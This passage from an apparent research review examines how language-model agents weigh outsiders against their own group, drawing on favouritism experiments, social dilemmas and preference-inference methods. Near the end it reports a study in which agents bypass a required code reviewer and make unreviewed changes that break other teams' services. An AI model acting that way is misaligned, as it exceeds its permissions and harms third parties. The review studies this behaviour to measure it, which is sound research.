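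People also reacted differently to losses than to gains. With the less attractive equal split, they chose the best total in 55% to 58% of decisions about penalties but only 25% of decisions about bonuses. Wang and colleagues' tables mix gains and losses. Everyone gets at least 6 points in the equal-penalty table, but in column 1 the outsider loses 21 points in the double-penalty table and 14 in the half-penalty table. The agents may have reacted to these losses as well as to the exchange rate. An experimenter could remove the losses by adding the same constant to every payoff, which wouldn't change what any agent with a fixed ω would choose.

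### The option to keep the points

The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment lost nothing by favouring a member of their own group. Chen tested whether it makes a difference when agents do lose something by it, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a peer from its own group and one from the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made several one-shot decisions in separate calls, so that no decision could affect the next.

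These decisions came in two versions. In the costless version, the agent splits 10 points between a member and an outsider and gets nothing itself. In the costly version, it can also keep points. Chen measured favouritism as the member's points minus the outsider's, and compared conditions that differed in one respect:

- The *label effect* is the increase in favouritism when the prompt shows the group labels, for agents that have not seen the log.
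- The *history effect* is the further increase when the agents see the log as well as the labels.

Some of the results, in points out of 10, were:

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
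| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When the agent could not keep points, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points. Among those twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agent could keep points. For comparison, Chen and Li's students, who could not keep any points, gave about two thirds to their own group, which is about 3.3 points out of 10 more than they gave the other group.

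GPT-4o mini, the model Wang and colleagues used, was one of the less biased models here. In their equal-penalty table, which also moves points one for one, its average choice gave the member 47% of the largest possible lead. In Chen's costless version, the label effect was 27% of the largest possible lead. The difference could come from the student personas or from the memory that Wang and colleagues' agents built up between trials. Wang and colleagues also told each agent that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, which may have encouraged agents to treat the group as a mutual-support arrangement.

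Chen attributes the fall in the label effect to the cost of giving, but part of the fall occurs because models that keep points have fewer to divide. In the costly version, the models that had seen no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points. An agent that keeps 8 points can favour the member by at most 2, even if it gives the outsider nothing. Its favouritism would fall from 10 points to 2 with no change in how it values one recipient relative to the other. The member's share of the points given away measures that relative value better than the difference in points does.

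*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result with a similar ambiguity. Twenty agents took turns complimenting, criticising or cooperating with a randomly chosen peer for 500 turns. Six small open models treated their own group better when group labels were visible and showed no bias when they were hidden. Lee then limited the most valuable friendly actions to two in every ten turns. The difference in treatment fell by about half or more for four of the six models, although the theory Lee was testing predicts more hostility when resources are scarce. But the simulation replaced any friendly action above the limit with a neutral one, which would shrink the difference even if the agents' attitudes stayed the same.

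Wording also explains some of the label effect. When the agent can't keep any points, the prompt includes the sentence "you receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted that sentence for GPT-4.1 mini, the share of answers that gave one recipient all 10 points fell from more than half to 25%, although no payoff had changed. Adding the option to keep points reduced the share to zero. The model never spends its points, so this option may matter because it gives the agent something else to do with them, not because giving now means keeping fewer. An option to discard points would test this. If it reduced favouritism just as much, self-interest would not be the reason.

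### A split is not a price

Points in the costless version always move one for one, like the tokens that Chen and Li's students divided, so the split does not show how large a member's gain must be, relative to an outsider's loss, for an agent to harm the outsider. An agent that only weighs payoffs gives the member everything whether its ω is 0 or 0.9, so the 9.57 points for GPT-5.6 Terra show little more than that its ω was below 1 in that setting. They do not show that Terra would let an outsider lose 2 points so that a member could gain 1.

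The version in which the agent gives up one of its own points for each point someone else receives comes closer to measuring how much it would sacrifice for others. However, the exchange rate is still the same for both recipients. To find ω, the experimenter could have the outsider receive 2, 3 or 5 points for each point the agent gives. An agent that still chooses the member when the outsider would receive three times as much has an ω below one third, provided it has no strong preference for equality.

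Changing the number of points is no substitute for changing the exchange rate. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effects per 10 points were about the same whether the agent had 4 coins to divide or 100. That is encouraging for applying an estimate at other stakes, but it does not narrow the range of possible weights, because the exchange rate was the same throughout.

### What the agent has seen its group do

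In the costly version, ten rounds of history usually mattered more than the label. History increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect generally grew with the number of rounds, though Terra reached its ceiling after two. On GPT-4.1 mini, history increased favouritism towards newcomers who carried the group's label but had never played (3.5 points) almost as much as towards familiar members (3.8 points).

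The points that models kept for themselves also complicate this result. After seeing a history, almost all the models kept fewer than 3 points, so they had more to give. Suppose an agent keeps 8 points and gives the member 2 before it sees the history, and gives the member all 10 afterwards. Its history effect is 8 points, but the outsider gets nothing in either case. The agent has become more generous to members relative to itself, but its ω may not have changed.

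Chen's scripted histories are better evidence that ω itself can change. They replaced the real log with one in which the agent and the others had followed a chosen pattern. In the *polarised* script, each group favoured itself. In the *egalitarian* one, everyone split the points evenly, and in the *counter-norm* one, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the last column below, the groups favoured themselves, but the member the agent could choose had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. The table shows favouritism towards the member in the costly version, with labels hidden so that the agents had to recognise the candidates from the log.

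| Model | Polarised | Egalitarian | Counter-norm | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.73 | 0.93 | −5.61 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

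All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider after the counter-norm script. If we interpret the choices as weights, Terra's ω is below 1 after it watches its group favour itself and above 1 after it watches its group favour the other side. The scripts showed equal generosity to other people overall, so a general lesson about generosity cannot explain the reversal. Imitation of the minimal-group experiments in the models' training data cannot explain it either, since people in those experiments favour their own group.

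An individual's past behaviour could outweigh the group's. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Experiments that measure ω should therefore use recipients who have no history with the agent, because otherwise the estimate may also reflect gratitude or resentment.

Events inside the group can also change ω without changing how the agent treats outsiders. In another test, two members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. Afterward, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models gave far less to members other than the two attackers. Most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and did not give more to the other group. The estimated ω would then rise even though outsiders were no better off. This is another reason to report both weights as well as their ratio.

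These effects depend on the prompt. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini disappeared, falling from 3.77 points to −0.10. On the nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company, and each result for a model comes from four to eight groups of agents, so differences between individual models are less certain than the overall pattern.

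### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all split the points evenly in the costless version, whatever the labels. Results from the scripted histories show that the three models do not count members and outsiders equally, although the even splits alone might suggest that they do.

Astra and Sonnet followed the polarised script almost as readily as models that had shown a label effect. Chen describes Astra's earlier fairness as self-fulfilling, because every copy opened with an even split, saw the rest of its group do the same, and kept splitting evenly. Astra's favouritism was 0.2 points when it was shown only its own scripted past and 5.0 points when it was shown only what others had done. A company that tests an agent only alongside copies of itself could therefore see fairness that would not last in a mixed population.

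Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied a group that favoured outsiders but largely declined to copy one that favoured itself. A weight ω slightly above 1 could explain this, but a taste for equal splits alone cannot, because both scripts call for unequal splits. Suppose ω is 1.2, e is 0.2, and the split starts even. Moving a point to the member changes the agent's utility by 1 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, and moving a point to the outsider changes it by 1.2 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the agent leaves the split even. If the group's example adds 0.5 to whichever move it supports, the agent still won't favour the member, at −0.1, but will favour the outsider, at 0.3.

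On this account, the even split hid a preference for outsiders. Opus 5.5 may instead have learned a specific rule against favouring its own side, which would fit better with its refusal to refund customers in Andon Labs' vending simulation. Varying the exchange rate would help tell these explanations apart, as it does whenever a flat prohibition is a possible explanation.

### A changed weight or an added norm

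Chen concludes that the models have no lasting attachment to their group and are conforming to what they have seen. If so, it may be wrong to say that history changes ω, the agent's weight on outsiders. That weight could stay constant while the agent has a separate motive to do what its group does, like the norm term that Carpenter and Robbett added for people. Chen's tasks cannot distinguish these explanations, because points always trade one for one, and either a lower weight or an added norm would shift points towards the group member.

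In the farm game, a lower weight on outsiders (ω) and a group norm that favors draining the marsh predict different stopping points when the gain changes. Suppose an agent with an ω of 0.5 and a gain of 8 stops draining its marsh when the harm reaches 16. After it watches other farmers drain theirs, it continues until the harm reaches 22. Its ω may have fallen to 8/22, or about 0.36. Or its ω may still be 0.5 while the norm makes draining worth 3 extra points, since 8 + 3 = 0.5 × 22. At a gain of 4, the agent with the lower ω would stop at a harm of 11, and the agent with the added norm would stop at 14. At a gain of 100, they would stop at 275 and about 206, respectively.

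An experimenter can run this test by pairing each of several scripted histories with a full grid of gains and harms, then fitting ω and the constant separately for each history. If only the constant changes between histories, a weight measured in one population can help predict choices in another, and the group's influence matters less as the stakes rise. If the weight itself changes, an estimate from an agent with an empty log applies only to such agents. Tests for a deployed agent would then need to use the kind of history it will accumulate, including logs in which the agents around it have been harming outsiders for some time.

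## Weights inferred from social dilemmas and from choice tests

A fitted weight also reflects any influence on choices that the fitted model leaves out, such as a group norm or a failure to think ahead. In October 2026, Abels and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by estimating language models' preferences and decision errors together, once from choices in social dilemmas and once from one-shot choice tests. The language models valued another person's money about as much as their own in the choice tests but gave it almost no weight in the social dilemmas.

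### What the agent can value

In each game, the agent plays with one partner, and their choices also change an environmental score. The utility function is

U = (m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + v·E) / 10

X is the agent's total earnings in tokens, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The *material weight*, m, is how much the agent values money, whoever gets it. The *altruism share*, a, is the part of that weight that goes to the partner, so at 0.5 a token for the partner counts as much as one for the agent. The *inequality weight*, q, is a penalty for each token of difference between the two players' earnings, or a reward if q is negative. The *environmental weight*, v, is the value of one environmental unit. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the scale.

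The material weight, the environmental weight and the size of the inequality weight must add up to 1. Without this rule, no data could separate the size of the weights from the agent's choice precision.

In the public goods game, each player decides how many of their 10 tokens to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the other player. Contributing a token costs the agent 0.4, gives the partner 0.9 and raises the pair's total by 0.5. In some scenarios contributions also damage the environment, here by 0.65 units per token at the standard stakes. An agent with m = 0.8, a = 0.5, q = 0 and v = 0.2 gives the monetary effects a value of 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2 and the damage a weight of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, so it contributes. If the environmental stakes double, the weight of the damage rises to 0.26 and the agent keeps its tokens.

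This is close to the farm game, with the environment in the fisher's place. The example agent gives a weight of 0.4 to a token for either player and 0.2 to an environmental unit, so its outsider weight, ω, is 0.5. The environmental stakes also vary separately from the monetary returns, so harm is not a fixed multiple of gain. In these scenarios, a selfish agent keeps its tokens, just as an agent that values the environment would. To distinguish the two, the researchers included other scenarios in which contributing helps the environment.

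The environment still differs from a fisher who loses money. Environmental units have no natural exchange rate with tokens. The researchers scaled the units so that, at the standard stakes, the gap between the best and worst environmental outcomes equalled the average gap between the players' best and worst earnings. With units twice as large, the same choices would have implied an environmental weight twice as large relative to the material weight. The environment also has no earnings, so the inequality term excludes it. An agent might, however, spare a fisher because the fisher is poor. Language models were also trained on much text about protecting the environment, which may influence their choices in ways that do not extend to a stranger who loses 10 points.

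### From values to a choice

The other half of the model turns values into probabilities. In a simplified version of the researchers' resource game, two players share a fishery. If the agent leaves some fish in the water, it loses 2 tokens now, but each player earns 1.5 more in the next round. If the agent cares only about money (m = 1) and values both players equally (a = 0.5), leaving the fish is worth −1 now and 1.5 later, a total of 0.5, or 0.05 after dividing by 10.

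*Choice precision*, β, works as it does in the simple logistic model. With a precision of 20, the log-odds of leaving the fish are 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. *Discounting* makes later rounds count for less. If the next round counts 80% as much as the current one, leaving the fish is worth −1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.2. The log-odds then fall to 0.4 and the probability to 60%.

*One-step planning* means ignoring later rounds. An agent may do this on only some decisions, so the model includes the probability that it happens, λ (lambda). The paper calls this probability ω, but it has nothing to do with outsiders. When the agent plans one step, it considers only the loss of 1 and leaves the fish 12% of the time. If λ is 0.2, the overall probability of leaving the fish is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 50%.

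*Repetition* adds a bonus to the log-odds of whatever the agent did last. If it took the fish last time and the bonus is 0.5, the log-odds of leaving them fall to −0.1 when it plans ahead and −2.5 when it doesn't. The probability of leaving them is now 0.8 × 47.5% + 0.2 × 7.6% = 39.5%. *Lapses* are random choices. If the agent lapses 10% of the time, the final probability is 0.9 × 39.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 41%. In the real games, the agent has eleven options, from 0 to 10 tokens, and the formula compares all of them at once.

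The agent's preferences stayed the same, but its probability of leaving the fish fell from 73% to 41%. A researcher who knew its precision but assumed it always planned ahead, without discounting, habits or lapses, would infer an altruism share of about 0.15 instead of 0.5.

### Low concern or short planning

A selfish agent that plans ahead takes the fish, because leaving them would cost it 2 tokens and earn it 1.5. A caring agent that considers only the current round also takes them, so a researcher who sees only this choice cannot tell which agent made it.

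Bayesian estimation accounts for both explanations, selfishness and short-sightedness. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be selfish or caring, has an 80% chance of planning ahead in either case, and picks the option it prefers 90% of the time. If it takes the fish once, the probability that it is caring falls from 50% to 22%. Repeating that choice can never lower the probability below about 17%, because a caring but short-sighted agent would take the fish too. A choice with no later consequences is more informative. If the agent then gives up 0.4 tokens in the last round so that its partner gets 0.9, the probability that it is caring rises to 72%.

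Abels and colleagues did this for all the parameters at once. Their software drew thousands of combinations of weights and behavioural parameters, favouring those that explained the choices well and were plausible beforehand. The spread of altruism shares across these draws therefore includes the uncertainty about planning. The researchers gave one-step planning an average prior probability of 20%, so when low concern and short planning explain the choices equally well, their method leans towards low concern.

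The approach predates language models. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) inferred an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and inconsistent discounting, and warned that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that treating every mistake as noise can lead a researcher to infer the wrong preferences. In one of its simulations, a person heads for a poor reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A model that assumes the person's choices are merely noisy infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

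More data cannot solve this problem completely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given suitable assumptions about how the agent turns preferences into actions. For example, an agent that does its best for its partner behaves exactly like one that wants to hurt its partner and always picks the option it likes least. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, which is about as simple as the first. The model of Abels and colleagues rules it out by assuming that choice precision cannot be negative. Few people would object to that assumption, but the assumptions about planning and habits are more open to dispute.

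### Three games and fifteen tests

Besides the public goods game, the researchers used two other social dilemmas. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, if the players' total contributions fall below a threshold, they may lose part of the money they kept, and the environment may be damaged too. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, players choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock, which can regrow or collapse. The public goods game is the closest parallel to a group that harms an outsider, because it is the only one of the three in which helping the partner damages the environment.

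Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. The scenarios varied the returns, the environmental stakes and how much richer one player was at the start. The partner followed a script described in the prompt, such as always contributing the same amount or copying the agent's previous choice, so the agent didn't need to guess what its partner would do.

Different partner scripts also help separate planning from concern. With the returns in the earlier example, an agent that contributes a token alongside a copying partner loses 0.4 now and gains 0.9 in the next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore contributes when its partner copies it but not when the partner's contribution is fixed, while a caring agent contributes in both cases.

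Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played the games under 24 personas (short descriptions of what the agent should value) and in a control condition with no persona. They played 100 scenarios ten times each, to show how much their choices varied, and the other 400 once. This comes to 1,400 episodes for each combination of model, condition and game, or 315,000 in total if every response was usable.

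The same models and personas also took fifteen choice tests containing 220 menus. Ten, including dictator choices and token budgets, came from earlier research on people, and the researchers designed the other five. No single test could determine every weight, so the researchers fitted the same utility function to all fifteen together. Because these choices have no later rounds, the fit needed only choice precision and lapses besides the weights.

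### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Without personas, the tests and games produced very different weights:

| | Choice tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism share | about 0.5 | close to 0 in all three |
| Environmental weight | high | close to 0 in the resource game; lower than in the tests in the other two |
| Inequality weight | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The environmental weight was also close to zero in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen, while Gemma's was somewhat larger. All three models gave the environment more weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the resource game.

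A final round of the public goods game illustrates what these weights imply. Suppose the returns are the same as earlier and the partner always contributes 5 tokens. If the agent contributes nothing, it earns 14.5 tokens and the partner earns 8. If it contributes all 10 tokens, it earns 10.5 and the partner earns 17. With no environmental effect, an agent with an altruism share of 0.5 prefers to contribute everything, while one with a share of 0 prefers to contribute nothing.

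An estimated altruism share of 0.5 is also the midpoint of the researchers' prior, so it could mean that the tests contained little information. The results with personas make this unlikely. When the instructions implied an altruism share of 0, the tests produced an average estimate of 0.009, and when they implied 1, the average was 0.958.

The gap also appeared in behaviour. The researchers used the weights from the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game, where planning cannot matter. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Muse and Qwen showed the clearest difference in the public goods game, where they left their partners with little. In the other two games, partners often did well because preventing a shared loss or avoiding overharvesting can also benefit the agent.

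In the games, the models put a low weight on the environment, but their weight on their partner was also close to zero. They resembled selfish players more than players maximising their coalition's payoff, so the low environmental weight does not show that they favoured their group over outsiders. Dividing one of these weights by the other would give a meaningless ω.

### Checking the method with instructed weights

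The personas provide a partial check on the method, because the researchers knew what they had asked each agent to value. They wrote the instructions in words and assigned target weights to them. For example, an agent told to care about its own money and the environment had a target of 0.5 for each. Only one of the 24 personas had no target, and its instructions were to care about nothing.

Estimated weights followed the targets closely overall. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the tests. But a high correlation can hide large errors, especially when many targets are at the extremes, as the average estimates of the material weight show:

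| Target | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

In the games, targets of one third and one half produced almost the same average estimate, although the correlation between the four targets and their average estimates is about 0.99. The method can therefore distinguish an agent that cares only about money from one that does not care about it at all, but it may not distinguish two moderate weights.

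Other errors depended on the setting. When the target for the environmental weight was 1, the average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the resource game. When the target was 0, the average was 0.029 in the games but 0.209 in the choice tests. The instructions may explain the 0.209, because none of the personas with an environmental target of 0 mentioned the environment, and the models may have kept whatever concern they had without instructions.

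A wrong estimate can therefore come from the estimator, or from an agent that did not follow or never received the intended instruction. The training experiments on GPT-4o had the same ambiguity. An experimenter can test the estimator separately by simulating choices from the fitted utility model with known weights and checking whether the method recovers those weights. If it does, the remaining errors come from the agent, its instructions or a utility function that does not describe the agent.

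The personas also leave out values of ω between 0 and 1, which matter most for distinguishing cautious agents from ruthless ones. When a persona values both players equally, each player's token counts for half the material weight. The environmental targets for these personas are either 0 or equal to the material weight, so an environmental unit counts for either nothing (ω = 0) or twice as much as a token (ω = 2). Checking the range between 0 and 1 would require new personas, such as one that counts a unit of environmental damage half as much as a token lost by either player.

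### Predicting one game from another

If the fitted weights describe something general about an agent, they should predict its choices in a game not used for fitting. Abels and colleagues first checked prediction within each game by fitting the model to three quarters of the scenarios and testing it on the rest. The model that fitted weights and decision errors jointly predicted better than one that kept the instructed weights and fitted only the errors, and better than one that fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

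They then used all the parameters from one game, without refitting, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal agent that had the instructed weights and almost always chose the best action. The transferred parameters predicted the exact choice at least as often as the ideal agent in most of the 18 combinations of AI model, source game and destination game, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. The exceptions were Qwen's transfers to the resource game and Muse's transfer from the resource game to the public goods game.

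The transferred model also assigned more probability to the observed choices in every case, but this result is less impressive because the ideal agent puts almost all its probability on one action, so the measure penalises it heavily whenever the observed choice is a different one. The number of choices predicted exactly is a fairer comparison.

Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other two games best, for all three models and on every measure. The researchers suggest that it shares features with both, because contributing has an immediate personal cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the resource game. The environmental and material weights from one game also matched those from another game more closely than the weights from the tests did.

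This is the best evidence so far that weights estimated from a language model's behaviour in one game can help predict its behaviour in another. But the agents tested for transfer had personas, and each had the same instructions in both games. An agent told to care only about the environment has an obvious reason to behave consistently. A deployed agent usually has instructions about its task, not about how to value everyone affected, so its weights may depend more on the setting.

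### Why the tests and games disagree

Choice tests sometimes predict cooperation in people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on a standard test of concern for others correlate with people's cooperation in a game where two players take turns deciding how to split a shared resource. But generosity in a dictator game barely predicted choices when cooperation took money from a bystander.

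The difference remained in the final round, so poor planning cannot explain all of it. One possible cause is that a model treats a prompt about players, rounds and earnings as a task of earning as much as possible, but treats a choice between two allocations as a question about fairness.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers described high-stakes dilemmas to language models in words, then added numerical payoffs to the same descriptions. In games where individual and collective interests conflict, adding the payoffs made choices matching the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that maximised the total 10.6 points less common. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, models made the selfish choice 91% of the time on average. But the tests by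 Abels and colleagues also showed numerical payoffs, so numbers alone cannot explain why the models were more selfish in the games.

Wording can affect choices even when the payoffs stay the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that models cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the instructions used moral language. Cook and colleagues shifted models' choices by presenting an allocation as a currency exchange. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so their results do not show how much of the gap would remain if the games were reworded.

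However, games do not always make language models selfish. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six identical models played a ten-round collective-risk game. Each player had 40 units, and if the group contributed less than 120 in total, everyone might lose what they had kept. In one condition, the risk of that loss was zero, so a contribution left the giver with fewer units and helped nobody. The table shows the average contribution per player in that condition.

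| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt stated no goal, and four of the five models behaved as if they ought to contribute. When the prompt said that only their own final cash payoff mattered, three of those four contributed far less. An implied goal may therefore have a large effect, but that goal can be to cooperate as well as to win. No prompt stated a group goal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stating any goal from the effect of stating a selfish one.

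These contributions also show how a utility function can mislead. At zero risk, a habit of contributing an equal share can explain giving away money that benefits no one, but no positive weight on anyone's payoff can. If the experiment had included only positive risks, that habit might have appeared in a fitted model as concern for the group. The weights in the games of Abels and colleagues could contain the opposite error, where a habit of keeping tokens appears as selfishness.

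Such a habit is especially likely in the final round. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B usually contributed an equal share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, as often when its group needed the money as when it did not. A newer Qwen model in the study by Abels and colleagues might have a similar habit, which would make its final choices look more selfish than its preferences are. Comparing the last round of longer games with single-round games would help check this.

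Theoretical results on how much such errors matter are mixed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very small error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred preferences. However, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that assuming noisy choices, as Abels and colleagues do, is much safer than assuming perfect ones. Better prediction in a new game is evidence that a fitted model has captured something useful, but this could be a habit that appears in both games rather than a preference.

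Another difference is that environmental tokens in the tests went to an environmental charity or paid for retiring European emission permits, while the environmental outcome in the games was an abstract score. A model could reasonably give more weight to a donation than to a score, so some of the drop in environmental weight may not be an inconsistency. The other person was a passive recipient in the tests but a player with earnings and a disclosed script in the games. A model that took a scripted partner to be a computer program would have little reason to give it money.

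Differences in reasoning effort may have contributed to the gap. The models took the choice tests with low reasoning effort, and the paper does not give the setting for the games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models cooperate less in economic games when they reason explicitly, so more reasoning in the games than in the tests could have produced a gap in this direction.

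Choosing between outcomes and acting in a game may also depend on different processes, in which case neither reveals a general preference. Huynh and colleagues asked their models which strategy would earn more on average. Three of the five mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing almost the same amount. The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman estimated from choices also didn't lead the models to write better, even when they could reason first.

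An experimenter could narrow down these explanations by presenting the same choice in two forms. The final round described earlier gives the agent eleven possible outcomes, from 14.5 tokens for itself and 8 for its partner to 10.5 and 17. A choice test can list the same eleven outcomes without mentioning players, rounds or contributions. The utility function treats the two versions identically, so if the agent chooses differently, the cause must be something the function leaves out. The experimenter could then add a stated goal, a scripted partner or earlier rounds one at a time to see which changes the choice.

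The farm game needs the same comparison, because an ω estimated when the partner has already signed may overstate how much the agent would protect the fisher during a real negotiation. Fitting ω separately to both versions, with the same gains and harms, would show how large any overstatement is.

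## Agent tasks in which helping a teammate harms someone else

The weights fitted to language models in choice tests did not match those fitted in social dilemmas, and an agent's work differs from both. When an agent edits code or divides up tickets, nobody lists the outsider's loss next to the group's gain. Three studies from 2026 used richer tasks in which helping a partner can hurt someone else. None fitted an outsider weight, ω, but each could do so with a small change.

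### Favours that break another team's service

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, ran pairs of agents in small shared code repositories. Each agent owns some files and cannot write to the other's. One agent, the requester, has a task that requires a change to a file owned by the other, the helper. The helper has a separate task that requires only its own files. Each agent earns 10 points for every hidden test it passes on its own task, so the helper gains nothing by helping. Under the rules, such changes must go through a reviewer, who stops responding after two warm-up tasks. In the next ten tasks, the requester can normally succeed only if the helper makes the change without review. The researchers call this unreviewed change a favour.

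Three other teams have services in the repository but no agent there, so they are outsiders. Five of the ten tasks are *traps*, in which the obvious change breaks at least one outsider's service. In one trap, the requester's service needs to fetch 1,000 records per page, but the shared limit is 100. The agent can complete the task by raising the shared limit, which affects every service that uses it, or by adding a separate limit for the requester, which harms nobody. The other five tasks are *twins* of traps, but no other team depends on the shared setting, so the obvious change is harmless. The tests that agents can run still pass after a harmful change.

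| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless warm-up | Harmful share of favours on traps, harmless warm-up | Tasks with a favour, trap warm-up | Harmful share of favours on traps, trap warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

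In the runs with a trap warm-up, the first two tasks were also traps, and the reviewer rejected harmful requests. The ten later tasks and all payoffs were the same as in the other runs, but the harmful share fell by 18 to 33 percentage points for three of the models. Much of the harm therefore probably occurred because the models lacked the information that a shared setting could matter to others.

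These rates are almost no help in estimating how much gain an agent would give up to protect outsiders, because the careful change earns the requester as much as the harmful one. An agent that foresees the harm should choose the careful change whether its ω is 0.01 or 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's record therefore suggests at most that its ω is above zero. Claude may also have been following a programmer's habit of leaving shared settings alone. An experimenter could check this by counting how often Claude makes the careful change in the twins, where there is nobody to protect.

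The researchers limited the helper's turns to vary how much it had to give up to help. GPT-6 Luna did favours on 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with 8 and none with 4. When it had 4 turns and was told to help once its own work was done, it did favours on 87%, so 4 turns were enough for most favours. This shows what the helper will give up for a colleague, but the other teams' losses stayed the same.

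### A penalty for harm, or only news of it

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm, using GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks per condition. In one condition, each agent lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team and saw a record of past penalties before each task. In two others, agents lost no points but received a report on the previous task's failures. The basic report listed the failed tests and the files that caused the failures, and the detailed report also identified the exact change responsible. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

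| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | No favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Basic report | 42 | 123 | 35 |
| Detailed report | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours by changing the members' payoffs. Suppose the obvious change earns the requester 20 points and breaks one test. Without the penalty, the group gain, G, is 20. With the penalty, each agent loses 10 points, so G is zero, while the careful change still earns 20. Even an agent that cares nothing for outsiders would now choose the careful change, so the drop in harmful favours isn't evidence that the agents care about outsiders.

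A single penalty size also cannot show how many points the helper would give up to spare another team a loss. Testing several sizes, applied to the helper alone, would be more useful in tasks with no careful alternative. If telling the helper that another team will lose 10 points deters it as much as a 3-point penalty, it values that team's points at 0.3 of its own. Dividing 0.3 by the weight it gives the requester's points would then give ω.

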